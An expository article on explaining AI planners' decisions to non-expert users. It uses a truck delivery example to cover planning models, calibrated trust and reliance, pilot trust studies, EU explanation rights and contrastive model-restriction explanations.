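# Explaining the behaviour of AI planning systems to non-expert users

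## What an AI planner does and what its users cannot see

An AI planning system, or planner, is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Engineers have built planners to route delivery trucks, control lifts, balance electricity networks and schedule a Mars rover's daily activities. The people who carry out a plan, approve it or wait for its results usually see only the list of actions, not the alternatives the program rejected or the facts it used, so they have little information for judging a step that looks odd.

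Researchers call the attempt to close this gap explainable AI planning. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017), an early statement of the problem, lists the questions people put to planners, beginning with "Why did you do that?" It also notes that a trustworthy and well-understood algorithm does not answer such questions by itself. Linear programming, for example, is a standard method for finding the best use of limited resources, but its results are hard to explain without appealing to authority.

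### A delivery problem

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave user-study participants a planning problem small enough to solve by hand. A driver at a depot must take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. Driving takes 10 minutes between the depot and the grocer, 15 between the grocer and the butcher, and 20 between the depot and the butcher, a route that crosses a bridge. The meat spoils after more than 21 minutes without refrigeration, and only small trucks are light enough for the bridge. The depot has three trucks. T1 is small and unrefrigerated, T2 is small and refrigerated, and T3 is large and unrefrigerated.

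A planner needs this information in a fixed form, the planning model. In their textbook, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use a common version with these parts:

- a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "T2 is at the depot"; a state of the world is the set of facts true at one moment, and any fact outside that set counts as false
- the starting state, I
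- the goal, G: the facts that must hold at the end (the butcher has the meat, the grocer has the cereals)
- the available actions, each with preconditions, pre(a), that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts, adds(a), and delete others, dels(a)
- a cost for each action.

The preconditions for driving T2 from the depot to the grocer are that T2 is at the depot, the driver is aboard, and a road joins the two places. The action's effects add the fact that T2 is at the grocer and delete the fact that it is at the depot. In symbols, an action *a* can happen in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the new state is (*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if carrying them out in order from the starting state leads to a state in which the goal holds. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid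 plan costs less.

In the delivery problem, the cost is time. The version that Krarup and colleagues use therefore gives each action a start time and a duration. It also allows facts to become true or false at set moments, so a model can include deadlines such as the one for the meat. Loading, boarding and unloading add a few minutes but do not change which truck is best, so the times here count only driving. The optimal plan sends T2 to the grocer and then the butcher, which takes 10 + 15 = 25 minutes. Going to the butcher first would take the same truck 20 + 15 = 35 minutes.

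### What the plan does not show

The written plan is to load both packages onto T2, drive to the grocer, deliver the cereals, drive to the butcher and deliver the meat. It omits the bridge, the weight limit, the spoilage time and the other two trucks.

Three trucks and two orders of visiting make six simple candidate plans, but the user sees only one. Of the other five, some were valid but slower, and others broke a limit. The user cannot tell from the chosen plan that T1 would have needed a longer route or that T3 could not have done the job at all.

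The limits that determined the plan are even harder to spot. The meat can spend only 21 minutes on the road without refrigeration, but on the short route through the grocer it would spend 25. T1 is unrefrigerated and so can't take that route, which is the main reason the plan uses T2. Because T2 is refrigerated, the limit doesn't apply to the plan the user receives, and a user reading that plan would have no reason to think about spoilage.

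The same thing happens in operational systems. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes the scheduler for NASA's Perseverance rover, which arranges activities in time subject to their constraints. When an activity does not fit, the scheduler leaves it out, and it can be difficult even for the specialist operators to work out which constraint was responsible. The team therefore built a separate tool, Crosscheck, which displays the schedule, identifies the constraints that kept an activity out and suggests which of them the operators could relax.

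A plan also depends on facts that it does not list. The 25-minute plan works only if T2's refrigeration does. If the unit broke down this morning and nobody updated the model, the planner will still find the plan valid and optimal, but the meat will spoil. Similarly, because the planner treats unlisted facts as false, it does not account for a road closure that nobody entered.

A user can therefore be puzzled by a plan for two reasons, which *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes in its survey of the field. One dispatcher may have every number right but not have worked through the combinations. Another may believe that T2 has no refrigeration and so think the plan would ruin the meat. The first dispatcher needs help with the reasoning, but that would not help the second, who needs to be told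 that T2 is refrigerated.

### Three kinds of planner

How much a user can find out depends partly on how the program arrives at its plan. The most established planners search over an explicit model of the kind set out above. They try out actions, keep track of the resulting states, and use rough estimates of how far each state is from the goal to decide which possibilities to pursue. The search procedure is separate from the description of the task, so the same program can plan for trucks or for satellites. Fox and colleagues quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott's maxim that a model should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that it should describe what can be done, not how to do it. This separation helps with explanation because one can change a fact or add a requirement, run the search again and compare the results. The International Planning Competition has compared these planners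 since 1998 (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026, *Planner Museum*).

Planning under uncertainty deals with actions whose results vary. If traffic sometimes blocks the bridge, a fixed list of steps may fail halfway, so the planner computes a policy, which gives an action for every state the truck might end up in. The planner chooses a policy based on how well it performs across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A good choice can therefore turn out badly, and an explanation has to cover events that may never happen.

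In the newest kind of planner, a large language model writes the plan itself. Until recently, most evidence suggested that such models could not plan reliably, but *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows that this has changed. The researchers wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains and compared language models with leading search planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best search planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from a few years earlier, solved none. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so its result does not depend only on familiar words.

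A standard search planner returns only plans that are valid in its model, but a language model may return an invalid plan or miss one that exists. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan through a separate program that checks validity. NASA took a similar precaution with its Perseverance rover. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models analysed orbital images and terrain data and set the waypoints for two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. Such a check can show that a plan will work, but not why the model chose that route over another.

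### Who is asking, and about what

A lay user is someone who works with a plan, or is affected by it, without training in planning algorithms. Lay users may still know a great deal about the task. A dispatcher with twenty years on the road is an expert on deliveries but may have no idea how the planner picks a truck. The butcher waiting for the meat may understand neither deliveries nor planners. An explanation in terms of bridges and spoilage times suits the dispatcher, but the butcher may first need to be told that the bridge has a weight limit.

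Developers and lay users want different explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the people who write the planning model from those who design the algorithm, since in most real applications these are different people with different skills. Algorithm designers can use a display of the search itself. Sreedharan and colleagues note that people debugging a system will tolerate explanations in the machine's own terms because they have already committed themselves to understanding it. Their tolerance is a poor guide to what lay users will accept. Fox and colleagues use the numerical estimates that steer a search as an example, pointing out that telling a user one action scored lower than another explains nothing, and that saying an action brought the goal closer only states the obvious.

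Users also ask different kinds of questions, such as what a step is for. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, with no visible benefit at the time. The plan makes sense once users know that the benefit came in the evening, when demand was too high for operators to reconfigure the network.

That account does not show why the planner chose this plan for the evening over a different one. To show that, an explanation has to compare the plan with an alternative. In the delivery case, "T2 carries the cereals to the grocer and then the meat to the butcher" describes what the plan does, while "T2 can take the short route because it keeps the meat cold" gives a reason for choosing it. Such a reason can also be tested. Sreedharan and colleagues require that a decision should change if the conditions given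 as its explanation turn out to be false. For example, an applicant whom a bank refused for lack of collateral should get a different answer after producing some. The reason given for T2 passes this test, because without refrigeration T2 would be no better than T1 and the 25-minute plan would no longer be available.

Both examples concern a single plan. A person may instead ask about the system as a whole, such as whether it ever puts meat in an unrefrigerated truck, or whether it counts drivers' breaks. Chakraborti and colleagues call explanations of one decision local and explanations of the whole model global. A good local explanation can leave global questions unanswered. The dispatcher who understands why T2 went out today may still be unable to predict what the planner will do tomorrow, when T2 is in the garage.

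### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Developers often hope that explanations will make people trust a planner. Trust is a user's stated willingness to depend on a system. Reliance is what the user does with its output: accepting a plan, changing it or rejecting it. The distinction goes back to research on industrial automation, where *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and a dispatcher who distrusts the planner may follow it because the company insists.

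Trust and reliance can each be too high or too low. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Counting how often people agree with a system cannot show whether they rely on it appropriately, since someone who accepts everything will score well whenever the system is usually right.

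Calibrated trust is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong, which requires more than a correct overall impression. Suppose a delivery planner produces a good plan on nine days out of ten. A dispatcher who is always 90 per cent confident is right about the average, but will approve the bad plan as readily as the nine good ones. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and capability, and add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. The dispatcher's trust lacks the specificity needed to catch the bad day.

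All of this is hard to measure. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. They could hardly separate how much they trusted an assessment from how trustworthy or accurate they thought it was, and their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Classifying images differs from planning, but there is no obvious reason why people would find these ratings easier to separate for plans. Asking people whether their trust is well placed does not help either. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users and found that those who trusted a system more also tended to think their trust was better calibrated, but one would expect the same of overconfident users. Rehman acknowledges that assessing actual calibration requires independent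 evidence of how well the system performs.

For some decisions that evidence may not exist. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibration only makes sense where the standard of correctness is known and the goals and options are fixed. Their example is a hiker who follows an AI tool's correct advice about the shortest path and gets hurt because the path offers no shelter from a storm. The delivery problem meets their conditions as long as everyone agrees to judge plans by total time. But a dispatcher who has promised the butcher the meat within 20 minutes has a good reason to reject the 25-minute plan and send T2 over the bridge first. A study that scored plans by total time would record that decision as under-reliance.

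## Deciding which decisions need an explanation

A planner makes far more choices than users want explained. Even the small delivery plan involves choosing a truck, a route and an order of stops, and a busy depot would repeat those choices all day. The dispatcher needs some explanation to avoid approving plans blindly, but explaining every choice would make the few that matter hard to find. Someone therefore has to decide which explanations are worth the user's time.

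### Trust, interaction and transparency

Fox and colleagues give three reasons why people need explanations from AI systems. The first is trust. For example, doctors who use a neural network for diagnosis need to be confident that it has a clear rationale. The second is interaction, because people increasingly work in teams with autonomous systems and need to understand why a system suggests something they would not have done. The third is transparency, by which they mean being able to find out why a system made a wrong or disputed decision. They link this to growing legal demands.

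The argument from interaction holds if the user can act on the answer. A dispatcher who can swap trucks can use the planner's reason for choosing truck T2. A driver who must follow the route regardless has less use for that reason, but may still notice that it is out of date.

Transparency matters most after something has gone wrong, so explanations of how a planner reached its decisions can usually wait until the work is over. Fox and colleagues regard planners as transparent because their programmers, at least, understand how they reach decisions. That may be enough for an engineer investigating a failure, who can examine the stored plan and planning model, but it does little for a lay user, who needs someone to translate them.

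The argument from trust is the weakest, because it holds only when the reasons for a plan give users grounds to trust it more.

### What an explanation can reveal

Suppose the planner tells the dispatcher that T2 can take the short route because T2 keeps the meat cold. If the dispatcher knows that its refrigeration broke down this morning, the explanation has revealed an error, and the dispatcher should reject the plan.

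In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched two automated agents, Hawk and Falcon, control a simulated sector. A display highlighted the aircraft each agent treated as relevant. Hawk was allowing for the risk that a faster aircraft would catch up with a slower one, but the controllers could see that the gap was closing at only 12 knots and judged Hawk too cautious. The display helped them find this error and gave them a reason to trust Hawk less in that kind of situation.

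An explanation can also reveal a preference that was missing from the planner's instructions. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes a problem with two packages, two destinations and two trucks. The planner uses both trucks and finishes at time 62. A user who wants to keep one truck in reserve would rather send a single truck to both places, even though that takes until time 104. The planner has made no mistake, so the user has no reason to trust it less, but they need to add the preference and get a new plan. Such cases may be common. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) cites an argument by the planning researcher David Smith that questions about mission plans often arise because users and planners have different preferences.

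In the electricity example from Fox and colleagues, the planner reversed the current through the transformer in the afternoon to keep the network within its thermal limits during the evening peak. A puzzled operator who learns this from the explanation has a good reason to trust the planner more, at least with preparations of this sort.

The same explanation could lead another operator, who knows that a large factory will be closed tonight, to realise that the planner is using the wrong demand forecast. A third might want to limit how often the transformer switches, and would discover that the planner does not account for this. Developers therefore cannot know in advance that an explanation ought to raise trust. If they judge explanations by whether trust goes up, they will count an explanation as a failure when it helps a user spot a bad plan.

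Explanations may not increase users' trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that adding explanations to a language model's plans did not significantly increase trust, and concluded that correctness was a key influence on it.

### How the questions change with experience

Krarup and colleagues describe how users' questions changed when engineers used a planner to automate drilling. During early development, people mostly asked how the system worked, to check that they understood the planning model and that it was correct. Once they knew the model well and trusted it, they were more likely to ask what a single action was for or what the alternatives were.

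The drilling users built their trust by checking the model before they asked much about individual decisions. A company that gives its dispatchers only a way to query single steps would leave out that stage. The drilling users also kept asking questions after they came to trust the system. But this was one project, and its early users were helping to validate the model, which people who receive a finished product may never get to do.

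Some experienced users ask about a single action because they don't want to work through the details of a model they fully understand. Others ask because they think they can do better than the planner. Borgo and colleagues point out that an expert's suggestion may improve the plan, because a planner cannot be expected to find the best one once a problem involves times and quantities, as most real problems do.

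Drilling is also expensive and dangerous. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) argues that explanations matter more as the cost or risk of a plan increases, because someone has to authorise the plan and take responsibility for the result.

### Pilots and the Emergency Landing Planner

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends a route, an approach and a runway to pilots who have to divert. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) tested how much of the planner's reasoning pilots should see. A version with Joseph Lyons as lead author was published in 2016.

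Twelve commercial pilots each worked through six diversions on a computer, two with each of three displays. The basic display showed the weather, runway and airport information for each option. The second added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt. The third also rated each stage of the flight and gave a reason, for example that the crosswind was too high for a safe landing.

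Average trust rose with each addition, although only the basic display and the one with reasons differed significantly in statistical terms. All 12 pilots preferred having the reasons, and one said they "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". Ho and colleagues mention an earlier simulator study that also shows pilots missing things, in which many preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and winds. Those who chose a worse option for its longer runway tended to crash.

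In half of the scenarios, the pilots knew something that the planner did not, such as that a passenger was seriously ill. The planner ranked airports only by the safety of the flight and landing, so its ranking was not the best one for that passenger. The researchers measured how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In these scenarios, the average was 0.20 with the basic display, 0.16 with the risk estimate and 0.42 with the reasons. The reasons may have led pilots to follow recommendations they should have resisted, and Ho and colleagues suggest over-trust as a possible cause. But the differences were not statistically significant and the scenarios varied, so this possible effect needs further study.

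Pilots are also experts. All 12 had flown more than 5,000 hours, and seven more than 10,000. They can judge for themselves whether a crosswind is dangerous. A lay user knows less, and so may be easier to mislead with a reason that sounds convincing.

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues repeated the comparison under time pressure. Twelve pilots acted as ground operators, each diverting six aircraft per scenario with a planner based on the same algorithm. Trust again rose with the amount of information, but the pilots checked the planner's recommendations less often. They looked at the weather reports or approach charts behind a recommendation 62 to 65 per cent of the time with the basic display, but only 28 to 44 per cent of the time with the risk estimate, with or without reasons. Adding reasons to the estimate did not significantly change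 how often they checked.

The pilots used the estimate to decide which aircraft to examine more closely. When they could see it, they explored other options for about 38 per cent of the low-risk aircraft and 77 per cent of the high-risk ones. Without it, they explored other options about equally often for both groups. This seems a sensible use of limited time. But the planner always recommended the option with the lowest risk by its own calculation, so the experiment could not show whether pilots who checked less would have missed a bad recommendation.

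### Would better testing be enough?

Some critics of explanation requirements think tested accuracy matters more, and they take their main examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. These critics argue that patients are safer with a system that has proved accurate than with a less accurate but explainable one, and that a general rule in favour of explainable systems would lead to more deaths.

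Much of this applies to planners too. A dispatcher learns more from a record showing that the last thousand deliveries arrived on time than from a plausible paragraph about today's route. The pilot studies suggest that giving reasons might make experts less critical, which would make evidence that the recommendations are good even more important.

Medical writers disagree about how widely to require explanations from AI. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds to critics of such explanations by arguing that even approximate ones can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions.

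Doctors can often test a diagnosis against what turns out to be wrong with the patient, but whether a plan is good depends partly on what people want from it. The Emergency Landing Planner could have estimated every landing risk perfectly and still sent the sick passenger to an airport far from a suitable hospital, and tests of its risk estimates would not have found the problem. Similarly, Fox and colleagues note that when one plan is slower but cheaper than another, which is better depends on how much the user values time and money. They also observed in 2017 that a number of planners could minimise the total time of a plan, but almost none could minimise other measures such as total cost. A planner may therefore minimise time because the software makes that easy, even if its users care more about cost.

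Users need an explanation of a particular decision when they can't tell whether something the planner leaves out matters to it. For example, a dispatcher who would like to keep a truck in reserve needs to know whether today's plan could have spared one, and how much later the packages would have arrived. Users don't need an explanation of every plan if they can allow for the omission themselves. Pilots can do this once they know that the planner doesn't account for passengers' health, and a line in the training manual is enough to tell them.

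### What European law requires

For some decisions, the law determines whether people are owed an explanation. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, the company that produced the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. According to an Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

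In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people significantly affected by a fully automated decision have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually used, concisely and in plain language. Giving a formula or describing every step is not enough, but it may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The court's main concern was that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

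This right applies when a system uses someone's personal data to make a decision about them without human involvement, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The choice of a route for a box of cereals does not qualify, but a planner's assignment of drivers' shifts might if nobody reviewed it and it seriously affected their income.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. A person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and only decisions with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, notes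 an exception for safety components in critical infrastructure, including road traffic and electricity supply.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date is unchanged. Its practical effect before December 2027 is less certain, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters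 into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Five questions about a decision

Where the law does not settle the matter, five questions can help.

1. What is at stake? Consider the worst plausible result, and include people who never see the plan, such as the butcher's customers.
2. How long can someone still reverse the decision? The operator can undo the transformer change in the afternoon but not during the evening peak, so an explanation that arrives in the evening is too late.
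3. Will it surprise the user? Krarup and colleagues trace the need for explanation to a mismatch between the plan and what the user expected. A departure from the usual plan, or from what the user would have done, is a good sign of one.
4. What can the user do with the answer? They may be able to change the plan, correct a fact, contest the decision or make other arrangements. The butcher can't reroute the truck but can warn customers about a delay.
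5. What will it cost to interrupt? A dispatcher planning tomorrow's routes has time to read. A ground operator diverting six aircraft does not.

If the stakes are high and the user can still intervene, the system should explain its decision before acting, unless the delay would be more dangerous than a mistake. For minor, reversible decisions, it only needs to explain when someone asks. If the user cannot intervene in time, the system can explain afterwards, when the user can use the explanation to complain or to correct the model.

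When the stakes are high, the system should show the facts on which the plan most depends, even if nothing about the plan would surprise the user. If T2's refrigeration fails one morning, the plan looks the same as on any other day, so a dispatcher who is used to it will not ask for an explanation. Having the planner choose plans that users expect would not help, because the expected plan would spoil the meat. In this case, the system should ask the dispatcher to confirm that the refrigeration works.

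A program can do some of this checking while the plan is under way. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater inspection robot that discovered, at time 215 in its plan, that it could not travel directly between two points. The plan needed that route at time 401. Software that monitored the facts the plan needed could report which later action would fail, and why, while there was still time to replan. It would not interrupt the operators about changes that did not affect the plan.

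For a pilot with a sick passenger and a few minutes to choose an airport, the risk estimate and a short note that the planner does not consider medical facilities would be more useful than a full account of its reasoning.

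## Finding out what users ask and answering with a second plan

A developer who wants a planner to answer questions first has to find out what people will ask. Fox and colleagues drew up a list of six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done?
3. Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?
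4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan now?
6. Why don't I need to replan now?

The wording of a question doesn't always show what the person wants to know. Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" about a long plan may not have noticed that a later step depends on the one they are asking about. In a short plan that connection is easy to see, so Fox and colleagues think the person more likely means "I would have done something else". People ask about replanning while a plan is being carried out, for example when a step takes longer than expected and the system continues with the same plan.

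### What people ask when they watch a plan

Researchers cannot tell which questions are common from a list they wrote themselves, so in 2021 Krarup and colleagues collected questions from 15 people with no background in planning. The participants received detailed descriptions of three tasks and watched a short animation of a plan for each. In one task a family crossed a river by boat, in another trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and in the third a robot arranged objects on a grid.

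The participants then watched each animation again and wrote down every question they had, the moment that prompted it and, if they had one, their reason for asking. They continued until they ran out of questions. This took an average of 44 minutes and produced an average of 11 questions per person, so a developer could repeat the exercise quickly with real plans and real users.

Asking about specific plans seems to matter. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues asked robotics experts to explain why planners behave as they do. When shown pictures of particular robot movements, the experts gave reasons they had not mentioned in answer to general questions.

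Krarup and colleagues collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, six "what" and five "how". They sorted 151 of the "why" questions into seven types. The examples below apply each type to the delivery problem.

| Type of question | Example | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than not in it? | Why drive to the grocer? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | Why load T2 rather than T1? | 35 |
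| Why is this action not in the plan, rather than in it? | Why not cross the bridge? | 17 |
| Why is this action before that one, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | Why deliver the cereals before the meat? | 10 |
| Why is this action outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | Why deliver the meat after the first 20 minutes, rather than only within them? | 6 |
| Why is this action at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | Why leave now, rather than at least half an hour later? | 6 |
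| Why is this action not in a certain period, rather than in it? | Why is there no delivery between minutes 12 and 20? | 2 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | Why did the square change colour in the animation? | 17 |

All seven types are contrastive questions, which ask why the plan does A rather than B. B is the alternative the user has in mind, called the foil. One participant stated the foil, asking why the son had swapped places with the fisherman when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. More often the researchers had to supply it. For example, they put "Why did the truck stop here?" in the largest group, assuming that the participant was comparing stopping with not stopping. Their finding that about 90 per cent of the questions were contrastive therefore depends partly on how they classified questions with no stated foil.

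A system that guesses the foil may answer the wrong question. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he was a robber. A dispatcher who asks "Why T2?" may mean "rather than T1" or "rather than waiting until tomorrow". The system should ask the user to state the foil, or at least to confirm the system's guess.

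Participants could ask anything about the boat crossing, and 65 of their 67 questions about it were "why" questions. For the other two animations, the researchers told them to ask only about decisions in the plan, which was bound to produce "why" questions. A stronger reason for caution about the results is that participants already knew the tasks well. In another study, which Krarup and colleagues mention, people assessed a program playing the computer game StarCraft. Over 70 per cent of their questions were "what" questions, mostly about things in the game that they could not see. A new dispatcher may likewise need to know what is in the trucks before asking why one of them went out.

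### Turning a question into a new plan

Krarup and colleagues answer a contrastive question by making the planner follow the user's suggestion and showing the result. They call this model restriction, because each suggestion restricts the plans that the planner can choose from. In the delivery problem, it works like this:

1. The dispatcher asks, "Why T2 rather than T1?"
2. The system turns the foil into a constraint: T1 must deliver the meat.
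3. It adds the constraint to a copy of the planning model.
4. The planner solves the altered problem. T1 must visit the butcher first and then the grocer, which takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes.
5. The system checks that the new plan is valid in the original model, then shows the two plans side by side. The T1 plan takes 35 minutes instead of 25.
6. The dispatcher chooses a plan or asks another question. A new question can add to the constraint on T1 or start again from the original model.

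Step 3 needs a workaround because PDDL, the usual language for planning models, cannot directly express a rule such as "the plan must contain this action". The system creates a new fact, *d*, meaning "T1 has delivered the meat", which is false at the start. It then adds *d* to the goal and to the effects of unloading the meat from T1 at the butcher's. In the notation introduced earlier, adds(*a*) becomes adds(*a*) ∪ {*d*} for that action, and *G* becomes *G* ∪ {*d*}. No other action makes *d* true, so every plan that reaches the new goal must include this delivery.

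To forbid an action instead, such as T2 delivering the meat, the system adds the fact "T2 has not delivered the meat" to the starting state and the goal, and makes that delivery delete the fact. No action can restore it, so any plan in which T2 delivers the meat fails to reach the goal. Both changes are to the model, so the planner that made the original plan can produce the answer without being modified.

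Every plan for the restricted problem is also a plan for the original problem. If the planner always finds the best plan, then, the user's constraint can never lower the cost. Writing Π for the original model, φ for the constraint, Π × φ for the restricted model and *c*\* for the cost of the best plan:

*c*\*(Π × φ) ≥ *c*\*(Π)

The difference between the two costs is the price of the user's suggestion. Using T1 costs 35 − 25 = 10 minutes.

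### Reading the comparison

Cashmore and colleagues say that a comparison should list the actions the two plans share, the actions removed, the actions added and the difference in cost. For T1 and T2, the list of shared actions would be empty, because loading and driving T1 are different actions from loading and driving T2. Everything would appear to have changed, and the dispatcher would have to look past the truck's name to notice that the stops are in a different order.

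Even so, the new plan would suit a dispatcher who had promised the meat within 20 minutes. It gets the meat to the butcher after 20 minutes instead of 25, although the grocer waits 35 minutes instead of 10. The dispatcher might instead ask why T2 doesn't go to the butcher first. A plan that does this also takes 35 minutes, which suggests that the extra time comes from the order of the stops and not from the truck.

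Sometimes comparing the original plan with a second one is almost enough to explain an action. Krarup and colleagues give the example of two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, which move two pallets to the right shelves in 20 minutes. Tom prepares the last shelf and then drives to another one, where it has nothing to do. When a user questions this move, the system forbids it and makes a new plan, which takes 23.5 minutes. Tom now stays at the shelf Jerry needs to reach, so Jerry cannot make the delivery and Tom has to fetch the pallet itself. The comparison shows that Tom moved in the original plan to get out of Jerry's way.

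The user decides when to stop asking. They may then adopt one of the new plans, decide that the original was right, or reject every plan and use their own. Krarup and colleagues' system does not prompt users to report their choice, so a company that wanted to know whether the explanations had changed anyone's mind would have to record which plan the dispatcher used.

### When the new plan misses the point

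Suppose the system had translated "Why T2 rather than T1?" as "The driver must load the meat onto T1". If the model allows unloading at the depot, the planner could load the meat onto T1, take it off again and carry on with T2. The new plan would take only a few minutes longer than the original, and the dispatcher would learn nothing from it about using T1.

Fox and colleagues point out that a planner required to include the user's action may then undo it. Forbidding the planner to return to the situation just before that action does not solve the problem, because it can still rejoin the original plan several steps later. The system can then compare the costs of the two routes to that point, but it may need to let the user suggest several actions instead of one.

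A planner may also include the suggested action without using it. In Fox and colleagues' example of two planetary rovers, the original plan has Rover 0 collect a rock sample and takes 53 units of time. If Rover 1 has to collect the sample instead, the plan takes 63 units and Rover 1 does all the work. A user who asks why Rover 1 does everything can require Rover 0 to do something, but the planner then drives Rover 0 to the rock and leaves it there.

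The user gets close to the reason only by setting a stricter requirement. When Rover 0 has to achieve one of the mission's goals without collecting the rock, the planner finds no plan, because Rover 0 cannot reach the soil sample and only Rover 1 has a camera that can take the required picture. Both facts are in the planning model, but the user would have to infer them from a series of plans.

Krarup and colleagues tried to rule out useless actions by requiring the user's suggested action to contribute to a goal. They tested this with the suggestion that Tom should prepare a shelf that nobody needs. With the ordinary constraint, Tom prepared the shelf and then did the original work, which took 23 minutes in all. With the stricter one, Tom took a pallet to the unnecessary shelf, put it down, picked it up again and delivered it to the right place. The action contributed to a goal only because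 of this pointless stop, and the plan took 29 minutes.

Users also have to ask their questions in the model's terms. In Krarup and colleagues' system, the user chooses one of the seven types and fills in the action. Users cannot directly ask why a pallet took so long to get from one shelf to another, because the model has no term for the time between two actions. The researchers suggest adding constraints one at a time to bring the actions closer together. This is a lot to expect of lay users, who may find it hard to phrase even a simple question. A dispatcher who wants "the usual Friday route" would first have to translate it into trucks, roads and stops.

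Sometimes the system has no new plan to show. If the dispatcher asks, "Why T2 rather than T3?", no valid plan uses T3, because T3 cannot do the job. Krarup and colleagues' system only reports that the planner found nothing, so the user can't tell whether the suggestion is impossible or the planner ran out of time.

The researchers generated random questions about 12 standard test problems, which gave them 840 altered problems. They allowed the planner three minutes for most of these, and it failed on 86. Some of the 86 may have been solvable, because the researchers had already replaced the problems they could prove had no solution. Telling a user "This cannot be done" might therefore have been false, while "No plan found in three minutes" would have been accurate.

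### When the user's plan is better

Adding a constraint cannot lead to a better plan if the planner always finds the best one, but many planners do not. In Krarup and colleagues' tests, constraints from random questions led to better plans for many of the harder problems. In one case, the plan's length fell from 256 units of time to 171, probably because the constraint kept the planner away from an unproductive part of the search.

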